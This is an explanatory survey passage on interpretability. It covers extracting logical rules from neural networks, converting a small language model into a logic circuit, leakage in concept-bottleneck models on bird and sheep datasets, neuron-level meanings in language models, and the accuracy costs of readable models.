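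The rule "IF low debt AND no late payments THEN approve" holds for the lender's original network. When D = 1 and P = 1, unit A equals J + 3 and unit B equals 1 − J. Since J lies between 0 and 1, A lies between 3 and 4, and B lies between 0 and 1. The score, A − 0.5B − 1.5, is therefore at least 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the network approves everyone who meets both conditions, whatever their job.

The full method also works backwards. It assumes that the rule fails, which restricts the output to the range for refusal, and then narrows the range of every unit in both directions. If no possible values remain, the rule always holds. If some remain, the rule may still be true, because the analysis treats each layer separately and can miss restrictions that involve several layers.

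Thrun found rules by starting from a single case and widening its ranges for as long as the proof succeeded. He applied this method to a network that predicts whether a robot arm's joint angles would drive its tip into the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if one joint is at or below 90.5 degrees and another is at or below 27.3 degrees. This rule covered 17.1 percent of all positions, but most rules covered far less. The first 100 rules together covered 47.8 percent of positions, and 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. No finite number of rectangular rules can fill the space because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Thrun doubted that compact rules could ever describe complex networks accurately, and suggested that "neural networks are their own best description".

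### Exact conversion

Complete coverage is possible when every input has a fixed list of possible values, as the lender's three answers do. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules achieves it for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. Each unit outputs either zero or a plain weighted sum, so NN2Rules divides the inputs into groups within which no unit switches between the two. In each group the whole network is a single weighted sum, which is easy to turn into rules.

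The lender's original network shows how this works:

| Group | Unit A | Unit B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, low debt | 2 + 2P | 0 | 0.5 + 2P | approve |
| Steady job, high debt | 2P | 0 | 2P − 1.5 | approve if no late payments |
| No steady job, low debt | 1 + 2P | 1 | 2P − 1 | approve if no late payments |
| No steady job, high debt | P | 0 | P − 1.5 | refuse |

These four lines match the lender's decision tree exactly. They are slightly longer than necessary because "low debt AND no late payments" is enough for approval but is split into two cases, with and without a steady job. NN2Rules builds all its rules in a fixed order of features, and Lal and Mithal acknowledge that this splits rules that could be shorter.

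For larger tables the number of rules soon passes what anyone could read, even though Lal and Mithal's networks had only nine hidden units:

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules that apply to a training case | Fidelity of those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
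| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The counts include only rules for the positive class. For census income, a plain list of every distinct positive case in the training data would have 1,793 entries, a seventh as many as the exact rule list. Dropping the rules that apply to no training case shortens the rule list to 553 and reduces fidelity only slightly. But on the nursery data, the shortened list matched the network's output on only 53.1 percent of the cases the network got wrong.

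*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) handles numerical inputs by converting a network into a tree in which each question is whether one hidden unit is on. A path through the tree fixes the state of every unit, so the network again reduces to one weighted sum. Ten hidden units give up to 1,024 paths, but many contain contradictory conditions and can be dropped, so most of the networks needed between 10 and 110 rules. Fidelity was 100 percent on every dataset, compared with 85 to almost 100 percent for ordinary trees fitted to the same networks.

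However, the conditions are now hard to understand, because each rule contains 9 to 11 inequalities, and each inequality can involve all the inputs. For the lender's network, the tree would begin by testing whether J + 2D + 2P is above 1, which is just the formula for unit A. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the tree grows exponentially with the network.

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, extend the method of deriving trees to image networks. They point out that the tree describes the network at one moment in training. If the lender retrains its network on this year's borrowers, last year's tree may no longer match it.

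### Rules compiled back into a network

A shorter set of rules that approximates a network can make the decisions itself instead of describing the network's. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented a pipeline that does this for medical tables in *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026). They train an ordinary network, fit a decision tree to its outputs, and write each path of the tree as a rule. They then build a second network from the rules, so its decisions can depend only on the conditions in them. Its units compare measurements with fixed thresholds, multiply the results for AND, and compute a + b − ab for OR.

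For breast cancer, the original network was 94 percent accurate and the 14 rules extracted from it were 89 percent accurate. Alsowail and colleagues then removed rules one, two or three at a time, rebuilding the network each time. Removing one rule reduced accuracy from 89 to 36 percent, while removing three others raised it to 92 percent. Ranking the rules by their contribution to the output led to a final set of four, which was also 92 percent accurate. For diabetes, eight of 31 rules reached 73 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for the original network.

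Building a network from the rules is exact, but extracting the rules from a trained network is not, and Alsowail and colleagues report no figure for fidelity. Selecting rules by accuracy may have lowered it, because a rule that reduces accuracy may correctly describe an error the original network makes. Removing that rule makes the classifier more accurate but less faithful to the original network.

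### A language model as a logic circuit

Extraction from larger networks has often failed. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* that earlier layer-by-layer methods often ran out of memory or time, or fell to chance level on larger tasks. In November 2026, the team converted every block of two small language models into logic.

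The main obstacle was attention, the operation through which each token draws on other tokens in the text. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the token and another called a key for each token it might draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and tokens with higher scores have more influence. Both factors in these products change with the text, whereas in the units above one factor was a fixed weight.

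For DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters in six blocks, the task was to sort tweets into four emotions. The conversion has these steps:

1. Keep only the training tweets that the network classifies correctly, 3,032 out of 3,257.
2. Start at the last block and work back to the first. At each boundary between blocks, sort the tokens into a small number of states (16 for the token that gives the answer, 64 for the others) that preserve the distinctions the next block uses.
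3. Replace each query and key with a short code, and the product of the two with a small table of whole-number scores.
4. Decide which tokens each token attends to. "Order selection" keeps all tokens whose score is close to the highest. "Rule selection" learns if-then rules for this instead.
5. Learn rules that give each token its next state. A condition might be that the token attends to at least one token with a certain code.
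6. Let the predicates that are true in the last block add points to the four emotions. The largest total decides.
7. Run the whole circuit and refit its rules to the states that it actually produces, since these differ from the network's.

The result is a circuit of yes-or-no predicates that ends in weighted rules. Li and colleagues compared it with a model that only adds up weights for the words in a tweet:

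| Model | Test accuracy | Agreement with DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | 100% |
| Circuit, order selection | 67.7% | 71.0% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| Word counts | 64.0% | 65.3% |

The circuit is a little better than word counts with order selection, so it captures something about how words combine. It is clearly worse than word counts with rule selection, where every step before the final points is a rule. On tweets from other tasks, the order-selection circuit agreed with the network only 62.3 percent of the time.

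Fitting the rules only to examples the network classified correctly made them more accurate but somewhat less faithful to the network. In one run, using all the training tweets instead lowered accuracy from 68.3 to 66.4 percent but raised agreement with the network from 71.0 to 72.0 percent.

People can follow the circuit's individual decisions. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, the circuit puts sadness 495 points ahead of joy. The code for "exhausted", which also covers "feel" and "alone", contributes 94 points to the lead. The code for "cry", which also covers "bad" and "lack", contributes 87. A state that "exhausted" shares with "heart", "miss" and "lost" contributes 82. These are the three strongest reasons, but together they account for only 263 points, and the rest comes from the starting values and 58 other predicates. Nobody could read the whole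 circuit, whose tables and rules contain 228,101 conditions when written out as logic.

The method is also far from handling the largest language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as DistilGPT2. Such models write text, choosing each token from tens of thousands, whereas the circuit chooses among four emotions. Li and colleagues leave text generation to future work. Depth may be another problem. With only the last block converted, the model agreed with DistilGPT2 on 89.9 percent of the tweets, and converting each further block lowered agreement by about four points. Li and colleagues prove that the circuit's error rate can't exceed the sum of the error rates of its parts, but with dozens of blocks that sum could be large.

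### Whether an imitation can explain the original

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with another at all. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. If people can't tell which explanations are correct, they can trust neither the explanations nor the model. Rudin argues that an explanation in perfect agreement would equal the original model, which would then be interpretable without a separate explanation.

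A lender can easily catch some wrong explanations by running both the extracted rules and the network on each applicant and discarding the explanation if the results differ. But the rules and the network can also agree for different reasons. Suppose the network approves an applicant with low debt, a clean record and no steady job, but would have refused the same applicant with a late payment. The rule "IF low debt THEN approve" gives the same answer as the network, but wrongly implies that a late payment would have made no difference.

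Rudin makes a similar point about the COMPAS dispute. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation could reproduce a model's predictions fairly well from race even if the model used only the other two. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term would suit TREPAN's trees, which describe what a network tends to do.

Exact conversion only partly answers the objection. NN2Rules produces an explanation with perfect fidelity, so explanations of black boxes need not be wrong. If race were an input and no exact rule depended on it, the lender would know that changing an applicant's race could never change the decision. But the 12,802 rules for census income show that a complete and correct account of a network can be as unreadable as the network. Rudin's argument does not cover the case where the explanation equals the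 original and neither is interpretable. In such cases, a sufficient reason, which is a short statement of the facts that settled one person's case, may be more useful than the full list.

The alternative is to let the rules decide, as in the breast cancer pipeline and the tweet circuit. Li and colleagues say that reading their circuit gives an exact explanation of every decision it makes. That is true of the circuit but not of DistilGPT2, which gives a different answer for 29 percent of the tweets. If the circuit classifies the tweets, this disagreement no longer undermines the explanation, but the circuit is still less accurate. Li and colleagues also estimate that the circuit would be faster, classifying a tweet in under two microseconds on a programmable chip, while DistilGPT2 takes about a third of a millisecond on a graphics card.

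Using the extracted rules instead of the network largely follows Rudin's advice to use a model that people can read, since the network is needed only to produce the rules before any real decisions are made. It is less clear how much accuracy this gains over learning directly from the data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks. Lal and Mithal compared trees learned directly from the data with those from a simpler version of TREPAN that generates no new cases. Using the network added 4.1 points of accuracy on contraception and 2.6 on cars, but only 0.2 on census income and nothing on nursery admissions.

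## Whether a concept score means what its name says

The rule "IF striped chest AND brown wing THEN this species" explains a decision only if the "striped chest" score measures stripes on the chest. With tabular data, the meaning of an input is rarely in doubt. A lender, for example, can check a debt ratio against the application form. But a concept score is computed from thousands of pixels, so it may carry information beyond the named concept or depend on a part of the picture other than the one named.

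### Leakage and grounding

Leakage is information about the class that reaches the prediction through concept scores but isn't part of the concepts' meaning. A score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would look at to judge that concept. Leakage and lack of grounding can each occur without the other.

Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common bird species, and only species A and B have striped chests. The model gives "striped chest" a score of 0.95 for species A, which has broad stripes, 0.85 for species B, which has narrow stripes, and 0 for the other two. When the chest is blurred in a clear photograph of a species A bird, the score drops close to zero, so the score is grounded. But it also leaks information, because a score of 0.95 identifies species A, while knowing only that the chest is striped leaves both A and B possible.

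Another model gives the same bird a score of exactly 1 for chest stripes because of its dark crown, which only A and B of the four species have. This score leaves two possible species, as the true answer about the stripes does, so it leaks no extra information about the species. But blurring the chest doesn't change the score, and a bird from a fifth species with a dark crown and a plain chest would also get a 1.

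Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage through mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much A reveals about B. A concept score Ĉ leaks information about the class Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true yes-or-no answer for the concept. Here the true answer about stripes reveals 1 bit about the species. The score based on stripe width reveals 1.5 bits on average, and the score based on the crown reveals 1. A score can also reveal more about a different concept than the true answer would. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a measure for each kind of leakage. With real networks, one can only estimate these quantities.

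### What the bird labels can support

The standard test for concept bottleneck models is CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. In their October audit, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated why models do so well on this test.

For each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, one paid annotator recorded which of 312 attributes it showed. The 112 concepts in common use are labeled by majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have identical labels. These species labels agree with the annotators' answers on about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises to 84 percent if we count only answers the annotator was sure of, so doubtful answers explain little of the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species label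 marks as absent, for example because only one sex has it. In the rest, the species label includes a concept that the annotator did not mark, often because the bird's pose hid it.

Giving every photograph of a species identical labels creates a shortcut for the model. Once it has recognised the species, perhaps from the head alone, it can answer all 112 questions correctly without using the wings or tail. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would match the species labels about 82 percent of the time. The two common models in the audit matched them 95 percent of the time, which suggests that they use the shortcut. The size of the gap is uncertain, because some disagreements are annotators' mistakes and a careful observer might do better than 82 percent.

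Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the annotators' answers alone. The best got 37.5 percent right, far above the 0.5 percent expected from guessing. But an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 72.6 percent, and a concept embedding model, which has a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score, reached 76.9 percent. The named concepts could support more than 37.5 percent accuracy, because the annotators' answers contain mistakes and record only whether a beak is curved, while a network can detect how curved it is. Still, about half of the models' accuracy may come from something other than the named concepts.

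### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Anyone who reads only the concept embedding model's scores misses part of its decision, because some of the information bypasses them. When Saralajew and colleagues fitted a new weighted sum to the scores, it named the species correctly 69.7 percent of the time, 7 points less often than the model. A weighted sum of the embeddings recovered most of the difference. When training used per-image labels, the 7-point gap grew to 15 points.

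Most of the information is in the scores themselves. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues trained variants of one model and measured how well a weighted sum of each variant's scores could name the species:

| Area each feature covers | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
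| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting features to patches of 33 by 33 pixels in pictures 224 pixels wide cut species accuracy from 72 to 43 percent. The lower figure is close to what the annotators' answers support, so much of the extra information came from outside the patch that best showed the concept. Smaller patches also lose genuine evidence, since nine pixels can't show the shape of a beak. The variants use different networks, which may differ in more than the area they cover, so the 29-point drop is not an exact measure of the information from outside the patch.

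The last row shows that training the scores to help name the species raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20. The scores became more useful for identifying the species but matched the concepts they are named after less often.

Information can also enter through the size of the numbers. The usual concept score is

score = ‖w‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where g is the network's list of features for the picture, w is the concept's list of weights, the bars denote length, and θ is the angle between the two lists. All concepts share the same g, so a long g can raise many scores at once, whatever the picture shows. In one standard model, the lengths explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the scores. Setting both lengths to 1 hardly changed concept accuracy but lowered species accuracy from 39.8 to 3.4 percent.

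### Checking the right part of the bird

Small patches make it possible to see where a score comes from, because each score is the strongest response of any patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the deciding patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part that the concept names:

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
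| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all images of a species shared the same labels, the model often used the head to predict labels for the body, wings and tail, because the head identifies the species well and the species determines every label. Labeling each image separately reduced this problem, but the model still rarely used areas near the tail or legs. Restricting a score to a small patch therefore doesn't ensure that it measures the named feature, because the patch can be in the wrong place.

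A second test works for models without patches. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part a concept names and measured how far its score fell. For the patch model trained on species labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for blurring a random area. But the fall was 0.76 for head concepts and only 0.14 for the others. For the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average fall was 0.03, and blurring a random area produced about half that fall. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, so the model's decision depended on that part even though the score a person would read barely changed.

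If the "curved beak" score mostly reflects the species, a birdwatcher who looks at the beak and corrects the score to 0 is mostly changing the model's information about the species rather than the beak. The audit did not test corrections directly.

### Why rounding does not stop leakage

Rounding would stop the leak through stripe width, because 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. It doesn't help when the model infers the concepts from the species. If the model recognises the crow with hidden wings by its head and scores "black wing" at 0.97, rounding turns the score into 1, which still reflects what is typical of crows and not what the photograph shows. Each species has its own pattern of 112 yeses and noes, so a model that reproduces the pattern has in effect identified the species.

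The audit confirms this. Rounding left species accuracy at 72 to 73 percent for the variant whose features cover the whole picture. Saralajew and colleagues also rounded the concept embedding model's scores and picked the species whose labels differed from them in the fewest places. This gave the right species 70.5 percent of the time, and the closest species differed in only four of the 112 answers on average. Rounding reduced accuracy more when training used per-image labels, which vary within a species. The accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 52 to 39 percent for the concept embedding model and from 57 to 52 percent for the ordinary model.

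### How many of the listed concepts are true

Concept accuracy can be misleading even with per-image labels. If a bird has 30 of the 312 attributes, a model that answers no to every question is right 90 percent of the time. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore look only at the concepts that a model treats as present. Their measure combines sparsity S (the share of concepts that are inactive for a picture), precision P (the share of active concepts that the annotator also marked) and class accuracy A:

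Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any of them is low. On CUB, one model that took its concept scores from CLIP without training on concept labels identified the species correctly 83.2 percent of the time, but its precision was 0.15 and its Clarity 0.33. It listed about 51 concepts per bird, of which roughly eight were true according to the annotator. A model trained on concept labels was less accurate, at 77.5 percent, but its Clarity was 0.72. It listed about 11 concepts per bird, of which roughly six were true. Models with similar ordinary concept accuracy can differ widely in precision. Two others had concept accuracies of 88 and 90 percent but precisions of 0.18 and 0.53.

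Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge, from the listed concepts, whether a model had classified a picture correctly. People's average confidence in each method had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. Neither measure tests grounding, because "black wing" counts as true if a crow's wings are visible, even when the model inferred it from the head.

### Rare signs of pain in sheep

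Rare concepts are a particular problem in medicine, where most patients lack most signs of illness. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a concept bottleneck to estimate pain from photographs of sheep's faces. Its concepts are eight states of the ears, eyes and nose from a clinical scale. The model classified 80.1 percent of 1,941 labelled regions correctly. Always choosing the most common state for each type of region would have been correct for 86.9 percent.

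| State | Regions | Share of its type | Share the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat (relaxed) | 762 | 87% | 98% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9% | 53% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 4% | 32% |
| Eye open (relaxed) | 629 | 86% | 98% |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14% | 59% |
| Nose in a shallow U (relaxed) | 296 | 89% | 24% |
| Nose in a shallow V | 35 | 11% | 37% |
| Nose in an extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% |

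The pooled figure is misleading in both directions. On ears and eyes together, the model was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the constant guess, and it found the rare signs of pain far more often than random guessing would. The whole shortfall came from noses, where the model was right only 26 percent of the time. But even with 91 percent accuracy on ears and eyes, the model missed two thirds of the flipped ears, the most severe ear sign.

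A misnamed concept can also make an explanation misleading, as happened with the nose scores. An extended V is the most severe nose state, and it occurs once in the dataset. In twelve test pictures that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán examined, the model reported it for six of the eleven noses, all of them relaxed. Each time, the score counted as evidence against pain, so a farmer would read that the sheep is not in pain because its nose is severely tense. The model had apparently attached this rarely used name to some visual cue that goes with healthy sheep.

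Accuracy on the final task can't reveal whether a concept score matches its name. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the concept labels from training, agreement with the true pain levels stayed almost the same (0.53 compared with 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but concept accuracy fell from 80 to 11 percent. The model still based every decision on eight scores with clinical names, though the scores mostly didn't match those names.

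The sheep model also lets the regions of the face exchange information before it scores them. Without this exchange, concept accuracy rose to 91 percent but agreement on pain fell to 0.45. When the "eye" score partly reflects the ears and nose, the model judges pain better, but the score describes the eye less accurately.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two bird species share every listed concept, a model without leakage can't distinguish them, however good its rules are. Most real lists are incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need.

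Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with very little leakage named 47.6 percent of the species correctly. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3 percent and detected the concepts almost equally well. The two models also used similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted concepts for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the low-leakage model.

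These results depend on a penalty used to train the hybrid. Without it, the overlap fell to 2.0, and correcting the hybrid's concepts hardly improved its predictions. The penalty is the class error that remains after every concept score is replaced with its true value. Minimising it trains the last step to use the true values and to take only the missing information from elsewhere. A further test applied the penalty to an ordinary network that was not directly trained to detect concepts, with the values of 22 hidden units replaced by true concept values. Those units came to track the concepts fairly well, and correcting them improved the predictions.

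Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concept list lacks and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. The defence therefore holds when the list is incomplete, corrections leave the extra information intact, and the last step has been trained to respond to corrections. It is weaker when new data differ from the training data, since leakage can then make corrections much less effective. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, arguing that all neural networks share this problem.

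Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems too strong. Such a model may often be wrong, but its concept scores determine every prediction, so a reader can see exactly why it was wrong. The hybrid's 22 named scores explain only part of each decision, and the rest comes from 500 unnamed numbers. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign but want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts. The hybrid at least keeps its unnamed numbers separate from the named scores, whereas the audited models mixed species information into scores with names such as "curved beak".

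### Single hidden units as symbols

A hidden unit used as a symbol, such as an image filter in NeSyFOLD, gets its name after training. Naming works best if the unit has only one meaning. Anthropic (2023) considered a single meaning unlikely for many units and gave the example of a unit in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Evidence from late 2026 is more favourable. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a unit extends its original job during training. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which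 doesn't contain "iy".

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what units add to a language model's output, rather than what activates them, in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A unit added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

Even with these two results, a unit needs further checks before it can serve as a predicate. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent depends on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With a high cutoff, "unit is on" might mean "mentions the Titanic", but with a low one the unit would also be on for many texts that don't mention it.

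A unit can also have a single effect but several causes. Shone and Dunlap found one that adds the name "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels. "Adds John" describes the unit's effect well, but the unit being on can mean that the input concerns either of these unrelated subjects. An automatic description of what activates the unit did not mention John. The figure of 1 percent is for concepts added at the same moment, so it doesn't rule out units that add different concepts in different texts.

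Rules can be long even if every unit has a perfect name. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open language models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of units grew about twentyfold. A complete account of one prediction would therefore have to mention far more units in the larger model.

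Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested units as ready-made predicates for harmful text. The units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

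## How much accuracy rules cost

Many researchers would expect readable units to do worse than trained classifiers because they believe that making a model readable requires some loss of accuracy. Others think there is often no loss, at least for tabular data.

### The disagreement

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) collects statements of both views. A slide from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, suggests that models become less explainable as they become more accurate. Caruana and colleagues wrote that in medical prediction "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility".

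In the paper that objects to explaining black boxes, Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as the lender's application forms. Rudin argues that complicated and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on such data once the features are carefully prepared. Rudin also argues that a comparison on one fixed dataset can understate the value of a readable model. For example, a lender who reads the rules may notice that the form counts some debts twice, and can then correct the data and train a better model.

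### Two sources of error

Dziugaite and colleagues don't try to define readability. They treat it as a restriction on which models a learner may choose. Start with a large class of models, such as all networks of a certain size together with all rule sets. Someone marks the readable ones, and the learner then has to pick from those alone. In either class, the learner picks the model with the fewest errors on past cases. The error of that model on new cases has two parts:

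error = lowest error of any model in the class + error added by learning from limited data

The restriction cannot reduce the first part, the approximation error, because every readable model also belongs to the larger class. It can reduce the second part, the estimation error, because a large class contains many models that fit the past cases by luck, and training may select one of them.

Learning theory limits how far luck can go. For every model in a class at once, the gap between its error on past cases and its error on new ones is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order of

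√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of past cases and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of cases for which the class has a model for every possible combination of answers. For the class of rules "refuse if the debt ratio is above c", d is 1. Some value of c approves any given applicant and another refuses the same applicant. But no value refuses an applicant with a ratio of 0.3 while approving one with 0.5. A network with many weights has a far larger d, so it needs more cases for the same guarantee.

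Suppose the lender's best possible rules would be wrong about 10 percent of applicants and the best possible network about 8 percent. With invented figures for the estimation error, the totals are:

| Past cases | Model | Best possible error | Added by limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Rules | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Few | Network | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Many | Rules | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
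| Many | Network | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

With few borrowers, the rules are one point more accurate than the network, but with many they are 1.6 points less accurate. If both estimation errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of borrowers, the network matches the rules as soon as the lender has 2.25 times as many borrowers as at the start.

The two-point difference in the best possible error is an assumption about this lender's data, and the actual difference could be zero. If borrowers repay exactly when they meet two of the three conditions, a short rule set is as accurate as any network, however many cases there are. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore see no contradiction between studies that find a trade-off and studies that find none.

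Simplicity can bring less benefit when a more flexible class contains a model that makes almost no errors. For such a class, the gap between training error and true error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. If the best network is nearly perfect and the best rules are not, the network may learn at the faster rate and lose little or no accuracy from its flexibility.

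The analysis assumes that each model is either readable or not, and that nobody uses the training cases to decide which models are readable. An analyst who keeps fitting rule lists until one looks sensible breaks the second assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### The set of equally good models

A readable model doesn't have to be the best one if it is almost as good. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a reason to think that such models are common. The statistician Leo Breiman had noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data satisfies

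training error ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

where θ is the loss one is willing to accept. If the lender's best model is wrong about 8 percent of past borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 9 percent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set can reasonably be expected to include models with other useful properties, such as using few features or never treating higher debt as a reason to approve. But a large set doesn't guarantee this, because all its members could be far from any short rule list. To prove that the set contains a readable model, we also need readable models to be spread closely enough through the larger class. Models are close together here if they give similar answers. If every model in the larger class is within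 a distance r of some readable model, and the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius r, then the readable model nearest the ball's centre is inside the ball and is therefore almost as accurate as the best model. Either condition can be hard to establish for a given dataset and kind of rule.

Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect check. If several standard methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set of good models may be large, and a search for a readable one is more likely to succeed. They also examined 52 datasets, fitting increasingly deep decision trees to some and polynomials of increasing degree to others. On all 52, the lowest training error fell at first, while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off, so extra complexity hardly helped, and the ratio shrank. This pattern concerns trees and polynomials, so it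 doesn't show that a tree can match a neural network on the same data.

### When good rules are hard to find

There may be an accurate short rule set that no one can find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas of the form "A OR B OR C", where A, B and C are each an AND of predicates, as in the lender's rule set. Even if such a formula fits all the data perfectly, no method can reliably find one in reasonable time as the number of predicates grows, unless a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly is false.

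The problem becomes easy if the learner may return a longer formula. Any "A OR B OR C" is equivalent to an AND of many small ORs, each with one predicate from A, one from B and one from C. With thirty predicates and their negations, there are at most 60³ = 216,000 such ORs. The learner can start with all of them, delete each one that is false for some approved applicant, and join the rest with AND. The resulting formula can be correct but may have thousands of parts. The learner also needs more data, because the number of cases needed to guarantee a given accuracy now grows with the cube of the number of predicates instead of linearly.

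In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary decision trees, which choose one question at a time, with GOSDT, a method that searches for the best small tree as a whole. On real data, GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes and were only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train.

### A rule list against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. A program called CORELS learned it from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list with the best balance of accuracy and length, and can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better:

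```
IF age is 18 to 20 AND sex is male             THEN arrest
ELSE IF age is 21 to 23 AND 2 or 3 priors      THEN arrest
ELSE IF more than 3 priors                     THEN arrest
ELSE                                           no arrest
```

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence that secrecy and complexity added little to COMPAS's accuracy in this county, but weaker evidence about rules in general. CORELS was trained on the county's own records to predict the same outcome it was tested on, an advantage COMPAS may not have had. COMPAS may also be less accurate than a black box could be.

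### Benchmarks on tables

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also compared rule learners with the methods that usually predict best on tables. These are gradient-boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The scores are macro-F1 on the 42 datasets of their component study, with most methods tuned for each dataset:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
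|---|---|
| Boosted trees (three versions) | 78.7 to 78.8 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (one curve per feature, plus some for pairs) | 77.9 |
| Random forest (an average of 300 trees) | 77.8 |
| FLARE | 77.7 |
| RuleFit (a weighted sum of rules taken from trees) | 74.4 |
| FLARE with about 33 rules | 74.0 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 |
| CART (a single decision tree) | 73.5 |
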